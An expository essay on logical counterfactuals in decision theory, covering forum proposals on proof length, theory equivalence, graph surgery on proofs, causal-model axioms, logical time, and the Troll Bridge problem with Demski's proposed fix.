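Proof length depends on the formalism. To address this, Hobson's third post defines when two theories are "trivial distortions of each other". A translation replaces each symbol of one theory with a fixed pattern of symbols from the other and translates longer expressions piece by piece. Two theories are equivalent if there are translations in both directions and, under each one, two expressions have a path between them exactly when their translations do.

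His example uses two small theories:

```
Theory 1 (symbols 0, a, b):
    a(b(x)) ≡ x
    b(a(x)) ≡ x

Theory 2 (symbols 0, f, g, h):
    f(f(f(g(g(x))))) ≡ x
    f(x) ≡ h(g(x))
    f(h(x)) ≡ h(f(x))
    g(h(x)) ≡ h(g(x))
```

Both theories describe the integers, although they look unrelated. In the first, a adds 1 and b subtracts 1. In the second, f adds 2, g subtracts 3 and h adds 5. So a(x) translates to f(f(g(x))), because 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and b(x) translates to f(g(x)). In the other direction, f becomes two a's, g becomes three b's, and h becomes five a's.

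Hobson proves that two theories are equivalent if the translations between them meet two conditions. First, the two sides of every rule must still have a path between them after translation. Second, translating a symbol into the other theory and back must give something with a path to the original symbol. If the theories have finitely many symbols and rules, checking both conditions requires finding only finitely many paths.

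The criterion preserves paths but not their lengths. In Theory 1, a(b(0)) is one step from 0. Its translation in Theory 2 is f(f(g(f(g(0))))), and Hobson's derivation from that to 0 takes four steps. As with polynomially equivalent proof systems, such differences can reverse a comparison of distances, so an agent still has to know which theory to measure them in.

Hobson proposes considering every equivalent theory and giving simpler theories more weight. He hopes this could make logical counterfactuals less dependent on an arbitrary choice of formalism.

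Averaging over equivalent theories might help with stored lemmas, which caused trouble for LaVictoire's ratio. Adding a provable equivalence as an extra rule connects only sentences that were already connected, so the enlarged theory is equivalent to the original. The average would therefore include versions of PA in which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is one step away from ⊤. But these versions take longer to write down. If each extra bit halved a theory's weight, adding a 300-bit theorem would divide its weight by 2³⁰⁰, and the average would hardly change.

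However, the number of bits needed to describe a theory depends on the language used, so the weights bring back some of the arbitrariness they were meant to remove. Hobson doesn't choose a measure of simplicity or say which quantity to average. An agent also couldn't calculate the average exactly, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of theories whether they are equivalent. It can only search for translations that prove two theories equivalent.

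The three posts end before defining a counterfactual, so they give no answer for the five-and-ten problem. Their definitions don't remove the spurious proof in that problem. PA proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 0", so the sentence has a path to ⊤ in PA's graph, and its translation has one in every equivalent theory. Weighting the theories can change the sentence's distance from ⊤, but it can't disconnect the two.

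### Changing part of the graph and recomputing the rest

Bunthut, another forum contributor, tries something like graph surgery on Hobson's graph, changing some sentences and recalculating the ones that depend on them, but says the attempt is not yet workable. It is meant to stop a reasoner from "outthinking the counterfactual", which means supposing something false, working out the truth from the axioms anyway, and reaching a contradiction.

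Ordinary proofs don't fit well into a causal graph because arrows pointing at a node can't easily represent both an inference that needs several premises at once and a sentence that has several separate proofs. Hobson's rules avoid this problem because each step has only one premise. But his graph is full of loops, so the result of recalculating could depend on the route taken. Bunthut deals with the loops by cutting the graph.

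Let e be a provable sentence, and suppose we want to know whether it would still be true under some supposition. Changing a single sentence on the way from ⊤ to e isn't enough, because a proof could bypass it through its double negation. So Bunthut changes a whole set of sentences, C, chosen so that every proof of e passes through at least one of them. C doesn't contain e itself or any sentences that it could do without. The procedure is then:

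1. Collect all the sentences that have a proof avoiding C. Call this set B.
2. For each sentence in C, suppose either the sentence or its negation, and connect whichever it is to ⊤.
3. Block every step that leads directly from B to a sentence in C or to the negation of one.
4. See what is reachable from ⊤ in the altered graph. If e is reachable and ⊥ is not, e would still be true. If ¬e is reachable and ⊥ is not, e would be false.

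The third step is the cut-off that prevents the reasoner from proving again what the supposition denies. Blocking only the edge from w to z wouldn't be enough, because a path could go from "w and ⊤" to "z and ⊤" instead. Bunthut therefore forbids using the same rule with the same values for its variables anywhere in the graph. This may also block harmless steps elsewhere, and Bunthut doesn't prove that it blocks every way of rederiving the original facts.

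Bunthut thinks a completed version might explain why logical inductors often give sensible answers to logical counterfactuals when they run for only a short time. If the supposition is closer to the consequence than to the axioms, a short search will probably find the path between supposition and consequence before an independent proof of the consequence. The cut-off would prevent the search from finding the independent proof, however long it runs.

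### Where the construction stops

An agent supposes one sentence, such as "A() = 10", but the procedure needs a set C and a decision about each of its members. Bunthut reports being stuck on how to get from the sentence to the set and those decisions.

In five-and-ten, the agent takes the five, so e could be "U() = 5". One possible cut goes through "A() = 5" and all its rephrasings, which means supposing that the agent acts differently. Another goes further back, through sentences about the outcome of the agent's proof search, which means supposing that the search turns out differently. Bunthut's definition allows both cuts and doesn't specify which one to use for "A() = 10", so this proposal doesn't return an answer for five-and-ten either.

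Bunthut suggests looking for restrictions on C that guarantee a definite answer, adding requirements from game theory, and then proving that all the remaining choices agree. The supposition alone may not determine an answer, in which case one would have to know more about the context of the question.

Even with a suitable cut, an agent would have trouble applying the fourth step. A search can find a path to ⊥, but if it hasn't found one, a longer path may still exist.

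### Darmani's objections

A commenter, Darmani, who had also got stuck while working on a similar problem for programming languages, thought Bunthut was paying too much attention to superficial differences of formalism. Darmani wrote that inferences with several premises needn't be a problem, because one can combine the premises into one or use a hypergraph, in which a single edge can join several nodes.

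Bunthut replied that inferences are restricted to one premise to ensure that everything beyond the cut comes from sentences that have passed through it, not because several premises are hard to represent. An inference with two premises might combine one that depends on the supposition with an old one from B, and it would then be unclear whether the two sides were still separate.

This reply overstates what the restriction achieves. Hobson's rules already allow premises to be joined with "and". If y is a supposition and b is an old theorem, a path can go from y to "y and ⊤", then to "y and b" by repeating the proof of b inside the longer sentence. So old theorems can still be combined with the supposition beyond the cut, and the separation depends on the ban on reusing certain steps.

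Darmani also recommended a computer science paper, probably a version of *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* (Halpern and Moses, 2018). In its main example, a sender has to transmit one bit over a line that delivers every message within five rounds. The sender should stop once it knows that the bit will arrive even if it sends nothing more. With the material conditional, no program can follow this instruction. Whenever the sender is about to send, "if I send nothing, the bit will arrive" has a false premise and is therefore true, so the sender should do nothing. But if it never sends, the bit never arrives, so it should send.

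Halpern and Moses solve this by also considering runs in which the sender departs from its program. To evaluate "if I send nothing now", they take runs that match the actual one up to the present. In these runs, the sender does nothing this once, and everyone follows the original program afterwards. The sender then transmits the bit exactly once, as it should.

Bunthut objected that this method is too close to causal decision theory, and that assuming no further departures makes it impossible to compare whole strategies. Applying the method to proofs would mean replacing X with not-X the first time X came up and then reasoning correctly, which would soon lead to X and so a contradiction.

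Another forum post, *sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals*, proposes evaluating counterfactuals by surgery on a graph of the propositions an agent knows. A counterfactual is valid only while the agent doesn't know that its premise is false, which keeps the agent from deriving arbitrary conclusions by explosion. But an agent in the five-and-ten problem that has proved it will take the five could no longer consider what would happen if it took the ten.

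## Whether proofs can give mathematical facts a causal order

The edges in Hobson's graph run both ways, so a path between two sentences doesn't show which depends on the other. Causal models specify the direction of dependence, and several people who worked on the proof-length conjecture looked for a similar direction in proofs.

### How a causal model answers a counterfactual

A causal model has one equation for each variable that it explains. Its other variables, called exogenous, get their values from outside. Halpern, in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, mentions an accident involving a poorly maintained car, where someone wants to know whether the manufacturer is at fault. A small model of such a case might be:

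```
serviced = reminded
worn     = not serviced
crash    = worn and wet
```

Suppose the owner got no reminder and the road was wet. The car then went without a service, its brakes wore out, and it crashed. Graph surgery shows what would have happened if the owner had had it serviced:

1. Delete the equation for "serviced", which cuts that variable off from its causes.
2. Set "serviced" to yes.
3. Solve the remaining equations again.

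The brakes are now sound and there is no crash. The owner still got no reminder, because the only equation linking the reminder to the service is gone.

A model is acyclic if its variables can be put in an order where each depends only on earlier ones. Solving the equations in that order always gives exactly one solution. A model with feedback may have one solution, several or none.

### Three laws of causal counterfactuals

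Galles and Pearl (1998), in *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals*, identify three laws that these counterfactuals obey:

- Effectiveness: a variable that we set to a value has that value.
- Composition: if setting X already gives W the value w, then also setting W to w makes no difference to anything else. For example, servicing the car leaves it with sound brakes, so servicing it and also fitting sound brakes has the same effect on the crash.
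- Reversibility: suppose that, with X set, setting W to w gives Y the value y, and setting Y to y gives W the value w. Then setting X alone already gives Y the value y.

In acyclic models, the first two laws are enough to derive all the others. These two laws also hold on Lewis's closest-worlds account, but reversibility doesn't. Reversibility adds something only in models with feedback. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) notes that in acyclic models it follows from composition. This is because at least one of Y and W has no effect on the other. If W has no effect on Y, setting W doesn't change Y's value. If Y has no effect on W, then W already has the value w without setting Y, so by composition, setting W to w doesn't change Y's value either.

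*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the three laws as true of all structural causal models. The claim about reversibility requires the equations to have exactly one solution after every intervention. In Halpern's example of a model without that property, X and Y can each be 0 or 1, and the equations are X = Y and Y = X. Setting either variable to 1 makes the other 1, but with no intervention, both could be 0 or both could be 1.

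### The same laws for provable implication

The participant in the May 2015 workshop who had suggested these laws as a test later tried them on the simplest kind of logical counterfactual. On this account, y is a consequence of x if PA proves x → y, however long the proof is. Sentences take the place of variables with values:

| Law | Translation |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness | PA proves x → x |
| Composition | If PA proves x → w, then it proves (x and w) → y exactly when it proves x → y |
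| Reversibility | If PA proves (x and w) → y and (x and y) → w, then it proves x → y |

Effectiveness is obvious, and composition also holds. The composition law here uses "exactly when" because Galles and Pearl use a stronger form than some later authors, as *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) points out. The propositional formula "if x → w, then (x and w) → y is equivalent to x → y" is true whatever x, w and y are, so PA proves it. If PA also proves x → w, it proves the equivalence, so it proves one side exactly when it proves the other.

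Garrabrant's length condition preserves only part of composition. If x → w and x → y both have short proofs and x has only long refutations, then "x and w" is also hard to refute, and y still follows from it. The converse may fail, because joining the proofs of x → w and (x and w) → y may give a proof of x → y that is too long, even if each proof is short enough on its own.

The workshop participant originally claimed that reversibility fails. After working through the logic, the participant concluded instead that it holds for a given x, y and w if and only if PA proves "(x → y) or (x → w)", which is equivalent to x → (y or w). The "if" direction is correct. If x is true, then y or w is true, and if w is true, the first premise of reversibility gives y. The second premise isn't needed.

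The "only if" is a mistake. The derivation treats "PA proves a → b" and "if PA proves a, then PA proves b" as equivalent, but the distribution rule of provability logic only lets us infer the second from the first. The second is true whenever PA fails to prove a, whatever b is. For a counterexample, let x, y and w be sentences for which PA can't rule out any combination of truth values. PA doesn't prove x → (y or w), so the condition fails. But PA doesn't prove (x and w) → y either, so one of the premises of reversibility is false and reversibility holds trivially.

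Together, the two premises mean that PA proves that y and w are equivalent if x is true. Reversibility therefore fails exactly when PA proves that equivalence and doesn't prove x → y. The proposed condition is necessary and sufficient only when the premises hold, and in that case it just restates the conclusion, since "y or w" is equivalent to y.

A real counterexample to reversibility uses two copies of one program that play a Prisoner's Dilemma and both defect. Let x be "2 + 2 = 4", y be "the first copy cooperates", and w be "the second copy cooperates". PA proves that each copy cooperates if the other does, so both premises of reversibility hold. PA would then also have to prove that the first copy cooperates, which is false. This confirms the original claim at the workshop that reversibility is not a general law of provable implication.

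It is doubtful that anyone should want proofs to give mathematical facts a causal order. If two copies of an agent must do the same thing, cooperation by both and defection by both are each stable, like the two solutions of X = Y and Y = X. A commenter on the result made a similar point about causal loops, which could also have several stable states, and suggested that the failure to produce a causal order might be desirable.

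Passing the other two tests also shows little. If PA refutes x, it proves x → y for every y, so all three laws hold and every conclusion follows. Halpern's longer list of axioms includes two that would detect problems of this kind. One is that a variable can't have two different values after an intervention, and provable implication violates its counterpart whenever PA refutes x. The other is that every variable has some value after an intervention, which provable implication also violates because PA often proves neither x → y nor x → not y.

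### Proof length as a kind of time

In causal models, one can often remove a loop by adding time. The equations X = Y and Y = X become a rule that sets each variable to the value the other had a moment before. Halpern describes this as a way to interpret equations with feedback. A stable state, such as both variables staying at 1, then corresponds to a solution of the original equations. If the variables start out different, they swap values forever. The workshop participant suspected that causal loops are generally a loose way of describing such processes, but allowed that logic might need real loops.

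In 2016, Jack Gallagher, another contributor to the forum discussions, suggested that proof length could serve as the missing measure of time. A proof of length k counts as an observation at logical time k, and influence runs only from earlier times to later ones. Gallagher thought this was the most natural way to break the cycles, and perhaps the only way.

If theorems are ordered by the length of their shortest proofs, each theorem comes after the ones its shortest proof uses, because the part of the proof that ends at any earlier line is a shorter proof of that line. So no chain of such dependencies can return to its starting point.

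The order applies to whole theorems, and cycles are harder to avoid inside a single proof. Logicians can draw a graph that tracks how a formula's influence spreads through a proof. *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility* (2000) shows that some short proofs must have cycles in this graph, and that removing them can lengthen a proof by more than any fixed number of repeated exponentials. For propositional logic the increase is smaller. Removing one cycle at most roughly squares the proof's length (Carbone 2014, *The cost of a cycle is a square*). These cycles don't mean that a theorem justifies itself, but reading a causal order directly off the steps of a proof would often require a much longer proof than the shortest one.

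### Censoring contradictions

Gallagher also needed a way to reason from a false supposition without explosion, and he called his method censoring. Ordinary deduction starts with a set of sentences and repeatedly adds everything that follows from it in one step. Censored deduction filters these additions to keep the set consistent. The simplest filter discards a new sentence if its negation is already in the set.

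Suppose the agent in the program version of Newcomb's problem deliberates for a long time and then takes one box. If we add "A() = 2" to the axioms, we can deduce both "The big box is empty" and "A() is not 1" in a few steps. Thousands of steps later, a trace of the agent's deliberation reaches the line "A() = 1", which the filter discards while keeping everything before it in the trace. In the resulting world, the agent's deliberation favours one box but the agent takes two, which is what graph surgery on A() would produce.

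A workable filter would also need a rule for two contradictory sentences that appear in the same step, since neither enters the set before the other.

*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* gives a version of Eisenstat's first counterexample that limits the agent's proof search. This version poses a more serious problem, because the misleading conditional, "if A() = 1 then U() = 0", has by far the shorter proof. If we suppose "A() = 1" and deduce step by step, we therefore reach the payoff of 0 first, and the filter then discards the payoff of 10. A rule that everything logically earlier than the action must keep its actual truth value doesn't help, because the misleading conditional is itself an earlier theorem and is true, so we would have to keep it.

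Eisenstat took Gallagher to be suggesting that some sentences in this example are logically prior to others. He agreed that this made intuitive sense, but he thought it was hard to find a general definition that matched our intuitions, and hard even to have intuitions about the general case.

The order can also be wrong in cases where everyone agrees on the answer. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a program that always agrees with A() and finishes sooner. The proof of its output is then shorter than the proof of the agent's action, so the prediction comes first in logical time. If influence runs only forward, the agent's choice can't affect the prediction, so the agent will treat the contents of the boxes as fixed and take both, as a causal decision theorist would.

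### Whose order it is

Daniel Satanove, who took part in the same discussion, doubted that proof length was the only option. Using the same order but delaying every statement of the form a + b = c by one time step would probably work as well. The delay is too small to put a theorem before one that its proof depends on, since even a single extra line adds more than one symbol. Satanove added that any strictly increasing function of the observation time should also work. That objection is weaker, because such a function leaves the order unchanged.

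Satanove also concluded that logical time should describe how a particular agent learns theorems, rather than be a fundamental property of mathematics. Proof length gives the order in which an agent would find theorems if it worked through all proofs from the shortest to the longest. An agent with a more directed search would find them in a different order.

Eisenstat saw problems with both views. If the order depends on what an agent knows, the agent should be able to ask what would follow from φ only while it doesn't know whether φ is true. But in some decision problems, such as a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent has to ask this about something it already knows. One could reply that the agent made a mistake by finding out too much, but Eisenstat had looked for a satisfying version of that reply and found none that survived other thought experiments. If the agent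 should ask anyway, then the order depends on more than the probabilities it assigns to statements, and explaining what else it depends on seemed to him to require a richer idea of an agent than anyone had.

The alternative is an order that is the same for everyone. Eisenstat found it absurd that there should be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122. Proof length does give an answer once we choose a proof system, but the answer can depend on something as trivial as whether we write numbers in base 2 or base 10. In binary, the standard method multiplies by adding shifted copies of one number, one for each 1 in the other. The first product takes four copies and the second takes six, so the first is easier. In decimal, the second has a shortcut, because 251 = 1,000/4 + 1, so the answer is 622,000/4 + 622. It's hard to believe that the choice of base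 determines which multiplication could influence the other.

Eisenstat acknowledged that "subjective" and "objective" carry many assumptions, and suspected that the right answer would feel like a third option. He also saw some merit in the idea behind proof length, because facts that are easy to prove tend to depend on few others and have many that depend on them, roughly as we would expect of early causes. He regarded LaVictoire's revised conjecture in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* as one attempt to make this precise.

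### Changing one fact of arithmetic

Even with an agreed order, surgery on a mathematical fact may change far too many other facts. Suppose we set 2 + 2 to 5. Almost any sum can be rewritten to include 2 + 2, so almost every sum would change. For example, 96 + 2 + 2 would equal 101 instead of 100. We could restore consistency by changing the axioms, but then we would be talking about a different system.

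A change to one variable in a causal model can also have many effects, so the size of the effect isn't the whole difficulty. In the model of the car, "serviced" has its own equation, which we can delete without changing the others. But "2 + 2 = 4" follows from PA's general axioms for addition, and deleting one of those would remove the basis for every other sum as well. PA therefore has no direct equivalent of the first step of graph surgery.

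If the graph contained only propositions that the agent knows, surgery on it would keep the change local. Someone who has never factored 3,871 can suppose that it is prime and conclude that 11,613, which is 3 × 3,871, has only the prime factors 3 and 3,871, without changing anything else they know. The supposition stays local because they haven't noticed that 3,871 is 7 × 7 × 79. But the counterfactual then depends on the agent's ignorance, so Eisenstat's objection to a subjective order applies.

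Local changes aren't always what we want, either. A reader of Garrabrant's *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* considered a graph with arrows to each theorem from the statements used in the first proof that a chosen theorem prover finds. Every positive whole number is the sum of four squares. The proof is general, so the arrow runs from this theorem to the statement that 310 is a sum of four squares. If we suppose that 310 is not a sum of four squares, surgery leaves the general theorem in place. The reader thought that a counterexample should overturn the general theorem, even if the theorem doesn't depend on its individual cases.

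### What a causal network of sentences would have to contain

*Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* sets out what a causal order of sentences requires. It treats a world as any set of sentences of arithmetic, consistent or not, and writes C(φ) for the world we get by correctly supposing φ. Nobody knows how to define C, but C(φ) should contain φ and should be the actual world if φ is true.

The network assigns each sentence to a node in a graph whose arrows never form a loop. Sentences at the same node lead to the same world when we suppose them. If C(φ) and the actual world disagree about ψ, a chain of arrows must lead from φ's node to ψ's, and the two worlds must disagree at every node along it.

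Garrabrant proves that C fits some network of this kind exactly when one can rank worlds so that C(φ) is always the highest-ranked world containing φ. This connects the causal approach to Lewis's, which selects the closest world. One reader suggested that the rank could represent how late a world first diverges from the actual one, which would make the rank a kind of logical time.

Both descriptions are also equivalent to a third condition, which is easier to test: C has no nontrivial cycles. The simplest nontrivial cycle would be two sentences φ and ψ that are consequences of each other but lead to different worlds. No ranking allows this:

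1. C(ψ) contains φ, and C(φ) is the highest-ranked world that contains φ, so C(φ) ranks above C(ψ).
2. C(φ) contains ψ, so by the same reasoning C(ψ) ranks above C(φ).
3. Both can't be true, so the two worlds must be the same.

A single clear example of such a pair would therefore rule out every acyclic network and every ranking. Garrabrant left open whether the correct counterfactuals contain such a pair.

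The outputs of exact copies of an agent can share a node in a causal network, because supposing that one copy cooperates plausibly leads to the same world as supposing that the other does. It is less clear where to put the outputs of two programs that agree 80 per cent of the time, since neither output determines the other. Eisenstat thought that LaVictoire's conjecture, which concerns degrees of support, would need a notion of an approximate causal network, if one exists.

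Besides the graph, the network Eisenstat described would need a full table of counterfactuals for each node, giving the node's value for every combination of its parents' values. A sentence with ten parents would need 1,024 entries. Only one entry describes the actual truth values, and many of the others describe mathematically impossible combinations. Filling in those entries means answering the kind of question the network was supposed to answer.

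The table would at least make it clear how to learn new facts. The agent would update the network's probabilities on those facts, as with any Bayesian network. But Eisenstat didn't know of any proposal that both defined a causal network and worked on some easy examples.

He then thought of a partial exception. One can put the agent's decision first, arrange all other sentences in any order after it, and draw an arrow from every sentence to every later one. This gives the right answers in every case where a proof-searching UDT agent does. It fails on his first counterexample, because it treats everything that provably follows from the agent's action as an effect of that action.

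## What happens when an agent acts on these counterfactuals

LaVictoire claimed only that an observer can use his ratio to work out what someone else's program would have received for a different action. The observer has the code of A() and U(), chooses a list of axioms and measures the lengths of proofs from them, and none of this affects what the programs do. An agent that chooses by the same measure has to apply it to its own code, which now includes the code that does the measuring.

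### Measuring proofs about oneself

Suppose an agent looks for a payoff with a high ratio for each action and takes the action with the best payoff. "A() = 1" then implies, in a few steps, "the ratio recommended action 1", which is a statement about which short proofs exist. Both of Eisenstat's counterexamples rely on this kind of backward step. Replacing a plain proof search with the ratio doesn't remove it, because an agent following any rule takes an action only if the rule recommends it.

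The agent can only search proofs of up to some length n. Checking them all takes so many steps that a record of the search would be far longer than n symbols. The agent therefore can't discover its own action by tracing its search, which gives it some protection from explosion. But it also can't measure proofs longer than n. Suppose it has a 200-symbol proof that an action yields 10 and has checked that no proof of up to 10,000 symbols refutes this. The ratio is then at least 10,000/10,200, or about 0.98, though no real agent could complete such a check.

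Learning also causes problems. LaVictoire's answer to Eisenstat's first counterexample relies on a gap in proof length. If an agent proves Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for some other purpose and stores it, most of that gap disappears, even though the decision problem hasn't changed.

An observer can prevent this by fixing the axioms once. An agent could try to do the same by using stored theorems to find proofs but measuring the length of every proof from the original axioms. It would then need to know how long each proof is without the stored theorems, and whether a shorter one exists.

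### The troll under the bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* adds a story to Eisenstat's first counterexample and changes the payoffs. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can instead wade through the stream, which is worse than a safe crossing but better than an explosion. Demski credits the results to Eisenstat and thinks the story came from Benson-Tilsen.

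In the purely logical version, the dumb reason is an inconsistency in PA:

```
U():
    if A() = cross:
        if PA is inconsistent:  return -10
        otherwise:              return 10
    otherwise:  return 0
```

The agent looks for proofs of "if A() = a then U() = u" and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. It wades if it finds nothing in favour of crossing. Let B be the sentence "if A() = cross then U() = −10". PA can reason as follows:

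1. Suppose PA proves B, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. From its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that it yields 0.
3. PA has now proved two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. By explosion, PA then proves "if A() = cross then U() = 10", and it can verify that it has proved this. The agent crosses whenever such a proof exists, so PA also proves that the agent crosses.
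5. PA is therefore inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and U() = −10.
6. So if PA proves B, then B is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

In step 5, the agent concludes that crossing would be a mistake, but only because it has supposed that a proof of this exists. Löb's theorem then lets it drop the supposition and keep the conclusion. The agent expects −10 from crossing and 0 from wading, so it wades. If PA is consistent, a program that simply crossed would get 10.

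Demski's original derivation left out step 4, which came up in the comments. Another commenter pointed out that the original applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. If it were, one could suppose that PA is consistent, which amounts to "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and apply the theorem to get 0 = 1. PA would then prove that it is inconsistent. The version above avoids this problem because it finishes with both suppositions before using Löb's theorem.

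A third objection was that the result depends on the agent's default. If the last line of its code says "cross" instead of "wade", the agent can cross without having proved anything, and step 2 fails. Demski answers this by changing the troll so that it also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses by default. The agent then no longer seems to be controlling the consistency of PA, but it still uses a circular argument to reject crossing. Demski adds that an agent whose good sense depends on its default action would be worrying in any case.

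The Troll Bridge problem was originally meant to counter proof-length counterfactuals, and Garrabrant's conjecture does fail on it. B has a short proof, and PA can't refute "A() = cross", so the conjecture counts an explosion as a genuine consequence of crossing. LaVictoire's ratio gives the expected answer, 10, for an observer who adds Con(PA). But as with Eisenstat's programs, the agent can't avoid the problem by adding Con(PA) to its own axioms, because the troll can adjust its test to match.

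### Agents that weigh risks

Refusing to cross is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it can't prove the bridge safe. One would expect an agent that uses probabilities to do better. If it is 99 per cent sure that the bridge will hold, crossing is worth about 9.8 on average.

Demski considers an agent that assigns probability 0 to everything its logic refutes and probability 1 to everything its logic proves. The agent again follows the chicken rule: it crosses if its probability of crossing is 0, and wades if its probability of wading is 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and wades if the expected payoffs are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

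Suppose the agent's logic proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses. It can't have crossed for the expected payoff, because that would be −10 for crossing and 0 for wading. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent's logic proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent is certain of it.

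The size of the loss makes no difference. If an explosion reduced the agent's utility by only 0.000001, the agent would conclude by the same argument that crossing yields −0.000001, and it would wade and give up the 10. It never compares a small risk with a large gain, because it has become certain of the loss. This is much harder to defend than the behaviour of the agent that acts only on proofs.

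Demski claims that the agent doesn't have to be logically omniscient, as long as it accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. A reader objected that if the argument is about what PA can prove, an agent that hasn't found the proof may still expect to gain by crossing, but if it is about what the agent's search can find, Löb's theorem seems not to apply, because a finite search can't prove everything PA can. Demski replied that a bounded prover can still use a version of Löb's theorem about itself, given some extra assumptions, and cited Critch's bounded theorem. This makes the result plausible for limited agents, but whether it holds depends on the details of the search.

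Crossing at random now and then doesn't let the agent see that the bridge holds, because a troll of the same kind also punishes crossings that aren't made because crossing is a good idea. Demski connects the chicken rule to random crossing through a series of small changes. The agent can take an action when it has proved that it won't, when the action has probability 0, when the action has a probability below some small threshold, or at random with some small probability. In the last case, the agent reasons that if crossing provably yields −10, then any crossing must be either an experiment or an effect of the chicken rule. The troll punishes both, so the argument from Löb's theorem still works.

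According to *Troll Bridge*, the same happens to an agent that explores and takes its beliefs from a logical inductor. Such an agent might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing. Demski leaves out the derivation for this case. A commenter on a related proposal didn't believe the argument and wanted to see what happens when a trader with 90 per cent of the market's initial money wants the agent to cross.

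A learning agent that does no logical reasoning can also fail to cross if the troll punishes its experiments, but this depends on what it initially expects. If it expects crossing to go well, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing. The failure in Troll Bridge affects agents that accept proofs, whatever they initially expect.

Agents need the chicken rule, or something like it, to avoid the spurious proofs in problems like five-and-ten, which Demski considers much more common than trolls. Yet every version of the Troll Bridge argument in the post uses some form of the rule.

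### Whether the agent is making a mistake

One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane when put in plain words. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It has then proved that it is consistent, which means it is inconsistent and the bridge blows up, so it had better not cross.

Demski agreed that this isn't obviously wrong, and answered with a chess example. A player can move her queen into danger and force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queen in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the rest, so she would too. So she doesn't make the move. She should have worked out what the move leads to before drawing conclusions about the sort of player who makes it.

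The commenter replied that such caution can be sensible, since someone whose skill varies from day to day and who has just made several bad moves should avoid plans that require precision. Demski conceded this, and granted that the agent's reasoning also makes sense if it is really analogous. A judgement with no independent basis is still objectionable, where the move looks bad only because the player expects to blunder afterwards, and she expects to blunder only because the move looks bad.

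This distinction seems to apply differently to the two versions of the problem. An agent that acts only on proofs has an independent reason for suspicion if it finds itself crossing. It can't prove the bridge safe and would never knowingly take the risk, so something has gone wrong. An agent that uses probabilities has no such reason, because it could cross as a calculated risk. Demski was prepared to concede the first case but thought the second was completely wrong.

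Another commenter defended the agent's apparent control over whether PA is consistent. If the agent does something its code implies it won't do, PA is inconsistent, just as it would be if a ball both stopped and kept rolling. Demski didn't find this absurd in itself, but objected that the agent is certain of an explosion partly because it expects one, and that agents who think this way do badly.

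Others tried to avoid the argument without rejecting it. A person at the bridge might think "I'm generally reasonable, so I'll be fine" and stop reasoning there. Demski pointed out that the harmful proof is short, so an agent may well find it before deciding whether to keep reasoning. An agent that stops early enough to miss the proof may also have poor estimates of everything else. For the same reason, a cap on proof length gives little protection in Troll Bridge.

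### Which rule to give up

Demski later proposed a different solution in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. It starts from the constraint that an agent's expectation for "what I would get if I did a" should equal its expectation for "what I get, given that I do a". If the two differ, Demski argues, someone can offer the agent a set of bets that it will accept and that together are certain to lose money. But if the agent calculates the first expectation from the second, it fails at the bridge.

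The proposal keeps the two expectations equal in situations that actually arise, without making them equal by definition. Suppose the agent has learned to expect 10 from crossing and 0 from wading. In the troll argument, we assume that there is a proof that crossing yields −10 and that the agent crosses. The proof doesn't change what the agent expects from crossing, so it may have crossed because crossing looked good. The troll then has no reason to blow up the bridge, and nothing shows that U() = −10. Without that step, Löb's theorem can't be applied, so this argument no longer produces the proof. The agent crosses and gets 10, and its two expectations agree.

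Demski therefore has to drop the rule that a proof of "A implies B" makes B certain given A. Under the usual definition of conditional probability, this rule always holds when A has a positive probability, so Demski also has to reject that definition. The replacement might be a basic kind of conditional bet, which pays out if A and B both happen and which the bookmaker refunds if A doesn't.

Refunding bets about the rejected action matters for learning. Take a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box and either $10 or nothing in the big one. One hypothesis is that the boxes' contents don't depend on the choice, so taking both always yields $1 more. Another is that taking one box yields $10 and taking both yields $1. Suppose the agent takes one box and gets $10. If bets about the rejected action stay open, nothing can ever refute the first hypothesis's prediction that taking both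 would have yielded $11, because nobody sees the result of taking both. If the bookmaker refunds those bets, only the result of the chosen action counts, and the first hypothesis does worse than the second whenever the choice was uncertain. For example, if the agent was equally likely to take one box or both, the first hypothesis predicts $5 for taking one box, but the agent gets $10.

Demski hasn't constructed such an agent. In the discussion of *Troll Bridge*, a commenter objected that it would have to expect 10 from crossing even after proving that crossing yields −10. Demski accepted this as a drawback necessary to solve the problem and argued that the agent would never actually see such a proof. A troll could still punish any agent whose expectations depart from what is provable, but then no agent could safely cross on such expectations.

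If Demski is right, this is a problem for the proof-length approach in general, not only for the formulas people have tried. Garrabrant's conjecture and LaVictoire's ratio both infer an action's consequences from a short proof of a conditional, which is the inference Demski wants to drop. They restrict it to proofs that are much shorter than the competing proofs, but the proof in Troll Bridge is short.

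### A weak predictor and a strong agent

The agent-simulates-predictor problem is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The agent can work out the prediction before choosing, and it then seems to have no reason to leave the small box behind. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the big box empty, and the agent appears to end up with less money because of its extra computing power.

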